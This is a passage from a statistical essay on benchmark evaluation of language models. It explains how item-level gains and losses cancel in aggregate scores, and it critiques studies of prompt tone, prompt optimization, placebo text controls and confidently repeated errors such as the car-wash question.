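| | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% | 19.7% |
| GPT-5.5 to Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% | 12.0% |
| | Omni-MATH hard | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% | 24.0% |
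| | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to Sol | SuperGPQA | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% | 15.6% |
| | Omni-MATH hard | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% | 15.0% |
| | IFBench | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% | 24.0% |

Every row has reliable changes in both directions. GPT-5.5 scored 7.3 points higher than GPT-5.4 on the mathematics problems but was reliably worse on 6 of the 100. The largest gain (7.3 points) and largest regression (8.3%) given in the abstract come from different benchmarks. From GPT-5.4 to Sol, the IFBench score fell by only 2.0 points, while 72 of the 300 items changed. Some changes on the mathematics problems also cancelled out over time. About a quarter of the items changed at each of the two steps, but only 15% differ between the first model and the last.

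To check for noise, Xu and Wu used a permutation null, which estimates what the procedure would report if nothing had changed. For each item, they pooled the 100 answers from the two models, split them randomly into two groups of 50, and reran the whole classification. They did this 1,000 times. For every benchmark and every pair of models, at least 95% of the shuffles produced no items that counted as reliably changed.

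They conclude from this that every flagged item lies above the noise floor, which goes a little too far. When nothing has changed, any flagged item is a false discovery, so a procedure that holds the false discovery rate at 5% should flag nothing in at least 95% of shuffles. A null count of zero therefore confirms that the procedure works as designed, but when many items really have changed, the same procedure allows some false positives among those it flags. A 5% rate would allow about 23 of the 457 flagged changes in the table to be false. The true number is probably lower, because Fisher's test is conservative and the 20-point minimum removes some borderline cases. Even 23 errors would not change the overall picture.

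I worry slightly more about the order of the runs. They collected all the answers from GPT-5.4 first, then all those from GPT-5.5, then Sol's. If something in OpenAI's service changed between these phases, it would show up in the shuffle as a difference between models. A second batch of GPT-5.4 answers at the end would have tested for this.

Their archive also shows how much a tester would miss with one answer per item. They picked one of the 50 answers at random for each item and model and checked which marks changed. Of the 457 reliable changes, 232 didn't show up and 18 showed up in the wrong direction. The single answers showed 396 changes in total, of which 51 were on items that were practically equivalent and 120 were on items that were inconclusive even with 50 answers.

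A reliable change can reflect something other than the ability of interest. IFBench has a strict marking rule and a loose one, which forgives certain surface differences in format. Between GPT-5.5 and Sol, the strict score fell by 3.9 points and the loose score by 0.04, so nearly all of the decline was in format. A format error is a real failure if a program has to parse the output, but a human reader might not notice it. The table uses the strict rule, so some of the 13.3% of IFBench items that regressed may have done so only in format.

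### The Reliable Change Index

An earlier study borrowed its method from clinical psychology, where therapists need to know whether one patient has really improved. The Reliable Change Index, which Jacobson and Truax published in 1991, divides the change in a patient's score by the standard error of that change. A result beyond ±1.96 counts as reliable. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, treats each benchmark item as the patient and repeated answers as repeated measurements:

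$$\text{RCI}_i = \frac{\hat{p}_i(\text{new}) - \hat{p}_i(\text{old})}{S_{\text{diff}}}$$

Here $\hat{p}_i$ is the fraction of the ten answers that were right, and $S_{\text{diff}}$ is a single standard error used for all items, estimated from how well the two halves of the answers agree.

Cacioli compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 3, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions. Llama's score rose by 1.6 points and Qwen's by 2.8. For each pair, Cacioli excluded the questions that both versions always got right or always got wrong, which were more than half of the total. Of the 952 remaining Llama questions, 34% improved and 28% deteriorated. Of the 652 remaining Qwen questions, 47% improved and 39% deteriorated.

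The index's weak point is that it uses the same standard error for every item. Llama 3 got 1,430 of the 2,000 items either always right or always wrong, so those items show no noise in ten answers. Including them in the average gives an $S_{\text{diff}}$ of 0.085, so any change of two or more answers out of ten counts as reliable. But for an item with a pass probability of 0.5, the standard error of the difference is 0.22. Even if such an item hasn't changed, two sets of ten answers will differ by two or more about 50% of the time, so the index would flag it that often instead of 5% of the time. Fisher's test would not flag a change from five right answers to seven, which has a p-value of 0.65.

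Cacioli reports that using separate standard errors for items of different difficulty flags even more changes, and takes this as a sign that the single value is conservative. The extra flags would be reassuring only if they were correct, and the number of other items flagged doesn't affect the calculation for items of middling difficulty.

The Llama totals are also inconsistent. The table lists 321 improved and 270 deteriorated items, which makes 591, or 62.1% of the 952. But it gives the total as 44.7%, which is 426 items, and the full-benchmark figures (11.0% improved and 10.3% deteriorated) also come to 426. This could be because one count required a change of three answers out of ten and the other only two. The published effect sizes would fit this explanation, but the paper doesn't mention it.

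The discrepancy matters for the permutation null. Cacioli shuffled the version labels 1,000 times in "block-level" permutations and reports that the 95th percentile of the number of items that changed in each direction was 229 for Llama and 299 for Qwen. These are almost exactly the values we would get if each changed item were equally likely to have gone up or down, which are about 230 for Llama's 426 changed items and about 299 for Qwen's 560.

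A shuffle would behave this way if it swapped all ten of an item's answers between versions as one block, because each change would keep its size and could only reverse direction. Such a shuffle tests whether improvements and deteriorations are balanced, as McNemar's test does, but not whether there are more changes than noise would produce. Shuffling the answers individually, as Xu and Wu did, does test for noise. I inferred this explanation from the published numbers, and it could be checked against Cacioli's public code.

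If the inference is right, the Llama result needs correcting. The paper reports that 321 improvements and 270 deteriorations both exceed the null of 229. But under such a shuffle, improvements and deteriorations add up to a fixed total, so they can't both be unusually high. With the smaller total, the matching counts are about 220 and 206, and neither exceeds 229. With the larger total, the threshold would be about 315, which only the improvements exceed, and barely.

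Even so, many of the changes must be real. Half of the 426 Llama items, more than 200, moved by at least five answers out of ten. An unchanged item has at most about a 4% chance of moving that far, so noise could account for perhaps 40 such moves among the 952 items. The Qwen changes were larger still, with a median of nine answers out of ten. The data therefore support the claim that items changed in both directions, but the percentages are unreliable, especially for Llama.

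The study also compared its results with a single run at temperature zero. Of the 425 Llama items that the index classed as changed, 179 (42%) showed no change in the single run. Of the 329 items that changed in the single run, the index classed 83 (25%) as unchanged. The abstract describes this 25% as a share of all unchanged items, but there were about 1,570 of those, so the single run falsely flagged about 5% of them. These error rates assume the index classified the items correctly.

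Clinical researchers can estimate noise from people who received no treatment. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026), which used the index on people practising empathy, estimated noise from its control group. It also adjusted the standard error because each participant's first score came from one conversation and the later score averaged two. For a benchmark, the natural control is a second set of answers to the old prompt.

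### Why extreme items drift back

Cacioli found that items with low scores under the old Llama model mostly improved and items with high scores mostly deteriorated. Among the items that started at 20% or below, 163 reliably improved and none deteriorated. Regression toward the mean would produce this pattern. Items with an extreme first result tend to have a less extreme second one, because the first was partly luck.

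If a model has a 0.5 probability of passing each of a thousand items and answers each one ten times, about 55 items will have two or fewer correct answers by chance, with an average of 18%. Suppose a tester picks out these "hard" items, writes a prompt to fix them and runs them again. They will now average about 50% even if the prompt does nothing, so it will appear to add 32 points on hard items.

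The way items were selected in Cacioli's data also contributes to the pattern. An item with no right answers under the old version stays in the analysis only if the new version got at least one right, so every such item must have gone up. Floor and ceiling effects add to this. Cacioli recognises that regression toward the mean explains much of the pattern by difficulty, but points out that it can't explain why Llama got worse at physics while Qwen got worse at law. That seems right, since chance alone shouldn't lower scores in one subject rather than another.

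The same thing happens when people select the best of many results. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, studied leaderboards, where the top model is likely to have been lucky as well as good. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software tasks, two of 173 models tied for first place with 79.2%. The researchers estimate that luck in the choice of tasks inflated this score by 0.9 points. The record rose 13 times in 2025, 7 of those times by less than 0.9 points. A tester who tries fifty prompts and reports the best score is also likely to report an inflated one.

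The simplest remedy is to select with one set of data and measure with another. Xu and colleagues used half of each benchmark's tasks to rank the models and the other half to score them again. Averaged over many such splits and 14 benchmarks, the winner's first score was off by 2.38 points. (They also offer a statistical correction that needs no split, which reduced the error to 0.73 points.)

For single items, the tester has to split the answers instead of the tasks. In the example with 55 hard items, the tester would collect a fresh set of answers under the old prompt and compare the new prompt's answers with those. The fresh answers would average about 50%, and the 32-point gain would disappear. With 50 answers per item under each prompt, the tester can use 25 from each prompt to pick out the items that seem to have changed, and the other 25 to estimate how much they changed.

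*Valuing Winners* (2026), which reviews such corrections for experiments with several treatments, notes that splitting the data into one half for selection and one for measurement widens the confidence interval and may also lead to the wrong choice of winner. For an item near 0.5, using 25 answers per prompt instead of 50 raises the standard error of the difference from 0.10 to 0.14. In cross-fitting, the tester swaps the two halves, repeats the selection and the measurement, and averages the two estimates, which recovers some of the lost precision.

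## Prompt changes whose gains and losses cancel

Politeness is a good first test of cancellation because the word "please" adds no information that would help answer a science question. In March 2025, Meincke and colleagues at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania published a comparison of prompts with polite and commanding openings. They ran GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on GPQA Diamond at temperature zero and collected 100 answers to each question.

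### "Please" and "I order you"

For GPT-4o, the choice of opening made little difference overall. When all 100 answers had to be right for a question to pass, the pass rates with the two openings differed by 0.0 points. The commanding opening did better by 3.5 points when 90 right answers were enough (p = 0.078) and by 4.0 points when a majority was enough (p = 0.065). GPT-4o mini did better with "please", by 6.6 points under the majority standard (p = 0.006).

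Scores on individual questions changed much more. The researchers list GPT-4o's ten largest differences in each direction. The polite opening raised the share of right answers by 61 points on question 158 and lowered it by 63 on question 105 (assuming they subtracted in the order they name the openings). The ten gains add up to 315 points and the ten losses to 399. Averaged over all 198 questions, the gains raise the mean by 1.6 points and the losses lower it by 2.0, so these twenty questions together shift it by only 0.4 points.

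The published p-values for single questions are not corrected for multiple comparisons, and the researchers picked the largest differences out of 198. A Bonferroni correction for 198 tests requires a difference of at least 3.66 standard errors, and 17 of the 20 differences meet that threshold. The three that fail are all gains.

However, the test behind these values treats the 100 answers as independent draws. Answers collected close together at temperature zero may share the same server conditions, and would then carry less information than 100 independent answers. A second batch with the same opening would have shown how much a question's result drifts when the prompt stays the same, but the researchers don't report one. Such drift is unlikely to explain differences of 60 points, but differences near 25 points are less certain. We also can't tell how many questions changed in total, since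 the list stops at twenty.

An instruction about how to format answers had a larger overall effect, but only under the strict standards. Removing it cut the share of questions always answered correctly by 8.6 percentage points for GPT-4o and 12.1 for GPT-4o mini. Under the majority standard, neither model's result changed by more than 1.5 points. The instruction seems to have made the models more consistent on questions they already usually got right, without helping them with many others.

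Both models have since been replaced. Neither reasoned before answering, and the researchers noted at the time that more advanced models existed, so these effects may be larger or smaller in current systems.

### Tone, personas and reasoning in other tests

Other tests of tone also find small average effects. In *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026), accuracy over ten runs averaged 88.70% with polite prompts, 89.04% with rude ones and 88.72% with threatening ones. The polite runs alone ranged from 88.25% to 89.65%, so accuracy varied more between runs with the same tone than between the averages for different tones. The average token count was 14% higher for polite prompts (1,366) than for rude ones (1,199), a difference that a table of accuracies would leave out.

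Small effects don't always cancel. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) compared very rude prompts with neutral and very polite ones on GPT, Gemini and Llama models. The rude prompts did worse in 27 of 36 comparisons and better in only 5. These counts overstate the evidence somewhat, because each rude result appears in two comparisons, but the pattern looks more like a slight general harm than random gains and losses. Llama scored 1.93 points higher on professional law with a neutral prompt than with a very rude one, while the results for Gemini were inconclusive. In *Mind Your Tone* (2026), however, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best with a threatening tone. An average over models could therefore hide opposite effects, just as an average over questions can.

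Personas, which are instructions to answer as an expert, give a clearer case of cancellation between subgroups. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) scored the quality of answers to 850 advisory and 284 conceptual questions. The most elaborate method, which used a search to supply the expert role, beat the plain prompt on advisory questions by 4.403 to 4.376 and lost on conceptual ones by 4.319 to 4.435. The difference over all the questions is less than 0.01. The advisory gain is so small that it could be noise. The conceptual loss is four times as large, and the paper attributes such losses to extra terminology and hedging.

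Asking for step-by-step reasoning also helps some models and harms others. *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (2026) tested eight open models on spatial questions about images, which they answered either directly or after a short written chain of thought. Reasoning lowered accuracy by an average of 2.1 points. Accuracy fell significantly for three models and rose by 1.9 points for one, InternVL3.5-8B. On a set of natural images that test depth perception, the average loss was 4.0 points, but only 1.3 without Phi-3.5-Vision, which lost 23.0.

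### Prompts that another model has optimized

A tester who rewrites a whole prompt can expect results to change on more items than one who rewrites only its opening words. In automatic prompt optimization, a language model rewrites the prompt. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, used GPT-5 to improve prompts for two smaller models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 Mini. In each round, they gave GPT-5 the items that the smaller model got right and wrong, and GPT-5 wrote a new prompt. From the second round, they also told it which items had changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong after its last edit. After at most three rounds, the program usually returned the prompt with the best score on a validation set. The test items were not used to write or choose the prompts.

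One of their benchmarks, LegalBench-Hearsay, asks whether a piece of evidence is hearsay under US law, which roughly means a statement made out of court and offered to prove that what it asserts is true. The original task description for GPT-4.1 Mini was one sentence telling it to decide whether the statement is hearsay. GPT-5 replaced it with a six-step procedure. The validation score rose from 76% to 96%, but the number of right answers on the 49 test items rose only from 35 to 36, because seven answers became right and six became wrong. With GPT-4o mini and its own optimized prompt, eight answers became right and nine became wrong, so 17 of the 49 results changed but the score fell by only 2 points.

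| Benchmark | Model | Test items | Recoveries | Regressions | Change in score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearsay | GPT-4o mini | 49 | 8 | 9 | −2.0 |
| | GPT-4.1 Mini | 49 | 7 | 6 | +2.0 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | GPT-4.1 Mini | 30 | 3 | 4 | −3.3 |
| IFBench (exact instructions) | GPT-4o mini | 42 | 6 | 4 | +4.8 |
| | GPT-4.1 Mini | 42 | 12 | 2 | +23.8 |
| PUPA (removing private details) | GPT-4o mini | 38 | 7 | 3 | +10.5 |
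| | GPT-4.1 Mini | 38 | 10 | 0 | +26.3 |
| MMLU (six subjects) | GPT-4o mini | 393 | 31 | 23 | +2.0 |
| | GPT-4.1 Mini | 393 | 17 | 8 | +2.3 |

In five of these nine rows, churn was at least five times the net change. This ratio is a poor measure of how much a prompt change affects results on individual items, because it grows without limit as the net change approaches zero. Reruns of an unchanged prompt would often produce a high ratio too. Churn as a share of the items is more informative, and it ranges from 6% to 35%. The net gain was statistically significant (p < 0.05, exact McNemar's test) in only two rows, GPT-4.1 Mini on IFBench and on PUPA.

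Over the 17 runs that returned an edited prompt, scores rose by an average of 7.9 points on the validation set but only 5.2 on the test set. The test gain was thus 66% of the validation gain, which matches one passage of the paper, but three others give 61%. In three of the 12 runs where the validation score improved, the test score fell. When the researchers gave an earlier version of the optimizer the test items as feedback, accuracy on a different selection of hearsay items rose to 95.3%, compared with 73.4% when they withheld the test items.

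### Can one run per prompt separate the prompt from noise?

Each test item in the table got one answer under each prompt, at temperature zero. Some of the 17 hearsay changes could therefore be due to chance, as Mitra and Mahmud acknowledge. When they reran an unchanged prompt on IFBench with GPT-4o mini, one of 42 results changed, compared with ten after optimization. On the 30 AIME problems, reruns of an unchanged prompt produced four, three and four correct answers. They report no rerun for hearsay.

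Chance alone probably doesn't explain the hearsay result. For 17 of 49 results to change between two runs of the same prompt, the average of $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is an item's probability of passing, would have to be about 0.35. That would happen if every item had a $p$ near 0.22 or 0.78. The IFBench rerun suggests that closer to one item in forty changes. Noise may be higher under an optimized prompt that asks for written reasoning, since a longer answer gives a small rounding difference more chances to change the outcome, but the prompt probably still caused most of the 17 changes. A single run can support that claim about the total if the tester knows how often results change when the prompt stays the same, but it can't show which of the eight recoveries would happen again.

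It also gives a shaky estimate of the net change. In a separate experiment, the researchers repeated the second and third rounds of optimization ten times for GPT-4o mini on hearsay, each time from the same first rewrite. The test score fell by an average of 5.3 points in five of these runs and 5.7 in the other five. That is a loss of about 2.7 items, compared with one in the main run. So gains and losses did not quite cancel on average, and the main run came out slightly better by chance. But the ten runs share their first rewrite and test items, so they are weaker evidence than ten independent optimizations would be.

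The experiment tested whether telling GPT-5 about recoveries and regressions helps. In the five runs with this feedback, an average of 3.1 of the 25 items used for rewriting changed per round, compared with 5.2 in the five runs without it (p = 0.024). Net gains were almost the same, at 0.3 and 0.2 items per round. The researchers call the result exploratory, which seems right because they made eight comparisons without correction. With five runs on each side, there are only 252 ways to assign the runs to the two groups, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.008, which is too large to pass a Bonferroni correction for eight tests.

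Single runs are also unreliable with newer models. In *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming*, Alarifi and Alam (2026) gave GPT-5.5 programming tasks in nine prompt styles, with nine runs per style. On one olympiad problem, a prompt that presented the task as a competition with other solvers had the second-highest mean score, 26.88 out of 100, because of two high-scoring runs. Its median was 20, the same as for most other styles. A tester who ran each style once could easily have ranked it first or last.

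### Adding meaningless text

All these prompts give information about the task or how to answer it. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) tested meaningless text instead. They generated 10,000 pseudo-words from random letters, filtering out strings that resembled common English words, and put about 21,000 characters of this text in a separate message before each question. The questions came from four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions) and SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions).

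Without the text, GPT-5.4 answered "Z" when asked which of several vowels has no vertical axis of symmetry, although Z is not a vowel. With the text, it correctly chose E. On another question, the model was right without the text, but with it the model added 11 and 9 to get 19.

To measure such changes, Zhang and colleagues compare each question's pass probability without added text, $p_i(c_0)$, with its average over $M$ different texts:

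$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} p_i(c_j) - p_i(c_0)$$

The mean of $\Delta_i$ is the ordinary change in the score. Instability is the mean of its absolute value, so gains and losses add up instead of cancelling:

$$\text{Instability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\Delta_i|$$

Worst-tail Degradation is the average loss among the $K$% of questions that suffer most. With the changes sorted from the most negative, $\Delta_{(1)}$, upwards, it is

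$$\text{WTD}_K = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{\ell=1}^{m} \Delta_{(\ell)}, \qquad m = \left\lceil \frac{K}{100}N \right\rceil$$

If, out of every ten questions, one gains 40 points, one loses 40 and eight stay the same, the average score doesn't change. But Instability is 8 points, and Worst-tail Degradation is 40 points at the paper's setting of $K = 10$.

Noise inflates both measures, because an absolute value can't be negative and there is always a worst tenth, even when the added text has no effect. The researchers collected 20 answers per question without added text and 20 with it, two for each of ten texts. If the text had no effect, a question with a pass probability of 0.5 would still show an average absolute change of about 13 points between two such sets. To estimate this noise floor, they randomly drew a simulated "before" and "after" from the answers without added text and calculated both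 measures. They repeated this 1,000 times and subtracted each measure's average from its observed value. For GPT-5.4 on MMLU-Pro, observed Instability was 6.7 points and the noise floor was 2.1, leaving 4.6.

The table gives the corrected values for two of the eight models, in percentage points. The last column uses the method from the previous section, which selects the worst tenth using one half of the answers and measures its loss using the other half.

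| Model | Benchmark | Score without text | Change in score | Instability | Worst-tail Degradation | The same, from split answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | MMLU-Pro | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 | 12.0 |
| | GPQA Diamond | 63.8 | +0.6 | 4.9 | 12.2 | 15.6 |
| | Humanity's Last Exam | 12.9 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 4.3 | 5.3 |
| | SimpleQA Verified | 50.0 | −0.9 | 2.4 | 11.0 | 14.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | MMLU-Pro | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 | 29.0 |
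| | GPQA Diamond | 63.1 | −0.8 | 6.2 | 21.7 | 26.0 |
| | Humanity's Last Exam | 11.5 | −1.5 | 3.1 | 18.8 | 22.4 |
| | SimpleQA Verified | 31.0 | +0.4 | 2.3 | 7.4 | 10.7 |

The split-sample values are all higher, so subtracting the noise floor seems, if anything, to understate the losses. The clearest cancellation was in GPT-4.1's MMLU-Pro score, which changed by 0.0 points despite an Instability of 4.3 and an average loss of 19.7 points in the worst tenth. Gains and losses didn't always cancel; the meaningless text raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's GPQA score by 8.5 points and lowered DeepSeek-V4-Pro's SimpleQA score by 5.9.

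On MMLU-Pro, the most improved tenth of questions and the most degraded tenth together account for 88.3% of the total absolute change. Noise would produce the same concentration. In the noise floors that the researchers publish for MMLU-Pro, the two tails account for between about 85% and 100% of the absolute change, depending on the model. Chance differences are also concentrated in the questions that a model gets right only some of the time. The split-sample results are better evidence that some questions really are sensitive to the prompt.

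Those questions differ from model to model. The correlation between two models' changes on the same MMLU-Pro questions averaged 0.00. Noise can hide a correlation, so the researchers also measured how well each model's changes agreed between two halves of its own answers. That correlation averaged 0.73 on MMLU-Pro, and they calculate that a true correlation of 0.30 between models would still have appeared as at least 0.22. When they compared the 50 questions (a tenth of the set) that degraded most on each of two models, about eight were the same, and five would be expected by chance. So a tester can't identify fragile questions on one model and avoid them on another. A model's own uncertainty about a question modestly predicts how much its results on that question will change (a correlation of 0.21), but barely predicts the direction.

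The main tests ran each model with no reasoning, or as little as it allows. A low reasoning setting sharply reduced both measures for GPT-5.4, and asking GPT-4.1 to think step by step cut its Instability on MMLU-Pro from 4.3 to 1.3 points. Performance on some questions still got much worse, even at high reasoning settings.

### Irrelevant text as a placebo

The results on meaningless text suggest a control for prompts similar to the placebo in a drug trial. If adding pseudo-words corrects some answers and makes others wrong, a new prompt that does the same may do so only because it adds text. Item-level changes are evidence of the effect of a prompt's content only if they exceed the changes that irrelevant text produces.

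Bellibatlu and colleagues separate the effect of rewording from chance by subtracting a model's agreement with itself on repeated runs from its agreement across two equivalent wordings. A change that survives this comparison can still come from the particular words used rather than the style they represent. On GPQA question 158, for example, the 61-point difference between "please" and "I order you" may have nothing to do with politeness. Zhang and colleagues found measurable instability with as few as ten tokens of nonsense (a token is a word or part of one), about the length of those openings. To attribute the difference to politeness, a tester would need to try several polite and several commanding openings and find the same gap on that question between the two groups. Alarifi and Alam make the same point about their own study, which uses a single prompt per task to represent each style.

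The placebo has to match the prompt in length and position. For GPT-5.4, the changes caused by 10 tokens of pseudo-words correlated at 0.59 with those caused by 100 tokens, but at only 0.08 with those caused by 10,000. So a long placebo would change the results on largely different items than a short prompt would. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026) recommends random text of equal length for a related purpose, to separate the effect of worked examples from the effect of a longer prompt.

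Realistic filler can itself affect accuracy. *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026) studied models that read several proposed solutions before answering a problem, and found that they did worse than when they solved it afresh. Solutions to unrelated problems, in a prompt of similar length, reproduced much of the loss, and the remaining difference was not statistically detectable. But 104 of the 192 wrong answers given with these unrelated solutions matched an answer in those solutions, so the placebo may have harmed accuracy partly by offering answers to copy. Pseudo-words avoid this problem, but they look nothing like a real instruction.

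*Form, Not Content?* (2026) studied prompts that help small models repair faulty code. Its placebo prompt kept the task and layout and replaced only the block of facts with an empty block of the same shape. The pilot version of this placebo accidentally destroyed the task description, which would make almost any real prompt look effective by comparison.

The comparison also has to treat the prompt and the placebo alike. Zhang and colleagues average each question's results over ten texts before taking the absolute value, so if one text raises a question's result and another lowers it, the two effects cancel within $\Delta_i$. A single new prompt isn't averaged this way, so its Instability would tend to be higher than the ten-text figure even if its content had no effect. A tester should therefore calculate the placebo's Instability one text at a time, using the same number of answers for each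 text as for the new prompt.

A prompt's effect on a single item can be judged against the spread across placebos. Suppose a model gets an item right 40% of the time without extra text, 80% with a new prompt, and between 35% and 85% with nineteen different irrelevant texts. The 40-point gain may be repeatable, but it isn't evidence that the instructions addressed the difficulty, because an irrelevant text produced a larger gain. Beating all nineteen would be more convincing, since a prompt with no specific effect would rank first of twenty only one time in twenty. A tester who checks many items this way still has to correct for the number of tests.

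Neither the politeness comparison nor the hearsay experiment included such a control. The hearsay prompts contain a legal procedure, so added length probably doesn't explain all 17 changes, but nobody has measured how many changes a page of irrelevant text would cause.

The distinction may not matter to a company that runs one model on a fixed set of questions, because a repeatable gain is useful whatever its cause. It matters to anyone who plans to use the prompt on new questions or with the next model, because accidental gains on particular questions give no reason to expect gains in either case.

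## Confident failures concentrated in one kind of case

Suppose two models each make about 50 errors per run on a benchmark of a thousand two-option items, so both score about 95%. The first has a 5% chance of error on every item. The second always gets the same 50 items wrong, all of them questions like the car-wash one, and always gets the other 950 right.

A tester can distinguish them by asking each question several times and taking the majority answer. With five attempts, the model with scattered errors gives a wrong majority only if at least three attempts are wrong, which has a probability of

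$$\binom{5}{3}\,0.05^3\,0.95^2+\binom{5}{4}\,0.05^4\,0.95+0.05^5 \approx 0.0012$$

Its expected number of errors falls from 50 to about one. The model with concentrated errors still gets 50 items wrong, because five attempts at a car-wash question all produce the same wrong answer.

Voting makes the model's most frequent answer even more frequent. If a model has a pass probability of 0.3 on a two-option question, the majority of five attempts is right only 16% of the time. Voting therefore raises accuracy on items the model usually gets right and lowers it on items it usually gets wrong. Agreement between attempts can also mislead users, who can tell that at least one answer is wrong when two differ but may be reassured by five identical wrong answers.

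### Rare failures on many prompts

Scattered errors are also hard to find, because a prompt that fails once in fifty answers will usually pass a short test. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, gave Qwen 2.5 7B the 5,694 prompts of AIRBench, a safety benchmark organised by types of risk. They collected five answers per prompt and then 150 per prompt in a separate run. GPT-4o mini judged whether each answer was unsafe.

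The share of unsafe answers barely changed between the shorter run (7.50%) and the longer run (7.54%), but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe answer rose from 771 to 1,554. Of the 4,923 prompts that had passed all five attempts, 790 failed at least once in the longer run. For a second model, Gemma 3n E4B, the share was 0.63% in both runs, while the number of failing prompts rose from 84 to 290.

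Collecting more answers to each prompt gives the model more chances to fail, but doesn't tend to raise or lower the average. A model that fails a prompt 2% of the time has a 90% chance of passing all five of five attempts, and a 95% chance of failing at least once in 150.

Even these failures were partly concentrated in certain prompts. If every prompt had the same 7.5% chance of an unsafe answer, about 1,840 prompts would have failed at least once in five attempts, and nearly all 5,694 would have failed in 150. Instead, 73% of the prompts never failed in 150 attempts, and the 1,554 that did fail produced unsafe answers about 28% of the time on average. Of the 771 prompts that failed in the five-attempt run, 764 failed again in the 150-attempt run. The later failures also tended to occur on similar prompts. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a statistical model on the five-attempt run to predict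 failures from a prompt's wording and meaning. Among the Qwen prompts that had passed all five attempts, the 10% it ranked riskiest included 25.4% of those that later failed.

Some of the 790 hidden failures are probably judging errors, since one unsafe mark in 150 is enough for a prompt to count. One of the researchers rated 200 answers and agreed with the judge on 80% of them. The researcher rated about a fifth of the answers that the judge had marked as failures as acceptable.

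### Three meanings of "confident"

Researchers call a wrong answer confident on the basis of three different measurements:

- **Consistency** is the share of repeated attempts that end in the same answer. Jo's twenty wrong answers out of twenty on the car-wash question are a measurement of this kind.
- **Computed probability** is the probability that a model assigns to an answer's words before it picks one. A tester can calculate it exactly for open models, whose weights anyone can download.
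- **Stated confidence** is what the model writes when someone asks how sure it is, such as "90%".

If a model answers in one word at temperature 1, the probability it assigns to a word is also the share of attempts on which it will give that word. At lower temperatures, it gives its most probable word more often than that. A model that assigns 51% to "walk" and 49% to "drive" will say "walk" almost every time at temperature zero, so perfect consistency at that setting doesn't show that the alternative was improbable. The model's stated confidence is generated text, and it may match neither the probability of the answer nor how often the model gives it.

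### Computed probabilities on the car-wash question

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured computed probability on seven open models. They asked about a car wash 100 metres away in six different wordings. They then began the model's reply with "Final:" and compared the probabilities of WALK and DRIVE as the next word. They report the result in log-odds, the natural logarithm of one probability divided by the other:

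$$s = \ln\frac{p(\text{walk})}{p(\text{drive})}$$

A positive score favours walking, which is the wrong answer. If we count only these two words, the probability of "walk" is $1/(1+e^{-s})$.

| Model | Mean log-odds | Probability of "walk" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +13.8 | 99.9999% |
| Qwen3-14B | +12.0 | 99.9994% |
| Qwen3-32B | +5.9 | 99.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | +4.7 | 99.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +2.3 | 90.9% |
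| Qwen3.5-27B | +2.2 | 90.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −2.4 | 8.3% |

Six of the seven models favoured walking in all six wordings, at odds that ranged from about 9 to 1 to about a million to 1. Even at 9 to 1, repetition makes things worse, since a single attempt would be right 10% of the time and the majority of five less than 1% of the time. (The last column converts an average over six wordings, so it describes a typical wording. The test also forces an immediate answer, and a model that reasons first could reach a different one.)

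To see what drives the answer, Li and colleagues varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, both for the car wash and for a control question about going out for coffee, where walking is sensible if the shop is near. The preference for walking faded with distance in much the same way for both errands (correlations between 0.80 and 0.97), but it was weaker for the car wash by an average of 2.0 to 10.1 log-odds, depending on the model. The researchers argue that if the models treated the car's presence as a strict requirement, they would favour driving to the car wash equally strongly at every distance.

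Qwen3-32B, for example, favoured walking to a coffee shop 10 metres away by 8.4 log-odds and to a car wash at the same distance by 4.9. The shortest distance at which it favoured driving was 5 kilometres for the coffee shop and 2 kilometres for the car wash. The errand affected the answer, but not enough to outweigh a short distance.

GPT-OSS-120B favoured driving to the car wash at every distance. Li and colleagues attribute this to a weak preference for walking, since the model assigned walking only a 71% probability even for coffee 10 metres away. They conclude that it weighs distance against the errand in the same way as the other models and gets the right answer by coincidence. This is plausible, but the increase in its preference for driving with distance is weak evidence for it. A model that took into account that the car must be at the car wash could still favour driving more strongly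 at 100 kilometres than at 10 metres, because the longer distance is a second reason to drive.

### The Heuristic Override Benchmark

A single famous question can't show how common such failures are. Li and colleagues wrote the Heuristic Override Benchmark, a set of 500 everyday prompts. In 142 of them, an unstated requirement overrides an obvious cue such as a short distance or a low price. They collected ten answers per prompt from each of 14 models at temperature 0.7, so the test can measure how consistently a model answers but not the probability it computes for an answer. A Qwen model graded the answers, and on a sample its grades matched those of human annotators 89.7% of the time.

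On the 142 prompts with a hidden requirement, the models were right 84.2% of the time on average. The table divides these prompts by type of requirement. The number of prompts of each type is inferred from the published percentages, since ten answers per prompt allow only certain fractions.

| Hidden requirement | Prompts | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| An object must be at the destination | 18 | 61.5% |
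| A step or time window must be met, such as opening hours | 24 | 81.7% |
| The place must offer the service needed | 38 | 83.9% |
| The chosen means must be able to do the job | 33 | 91.0% |
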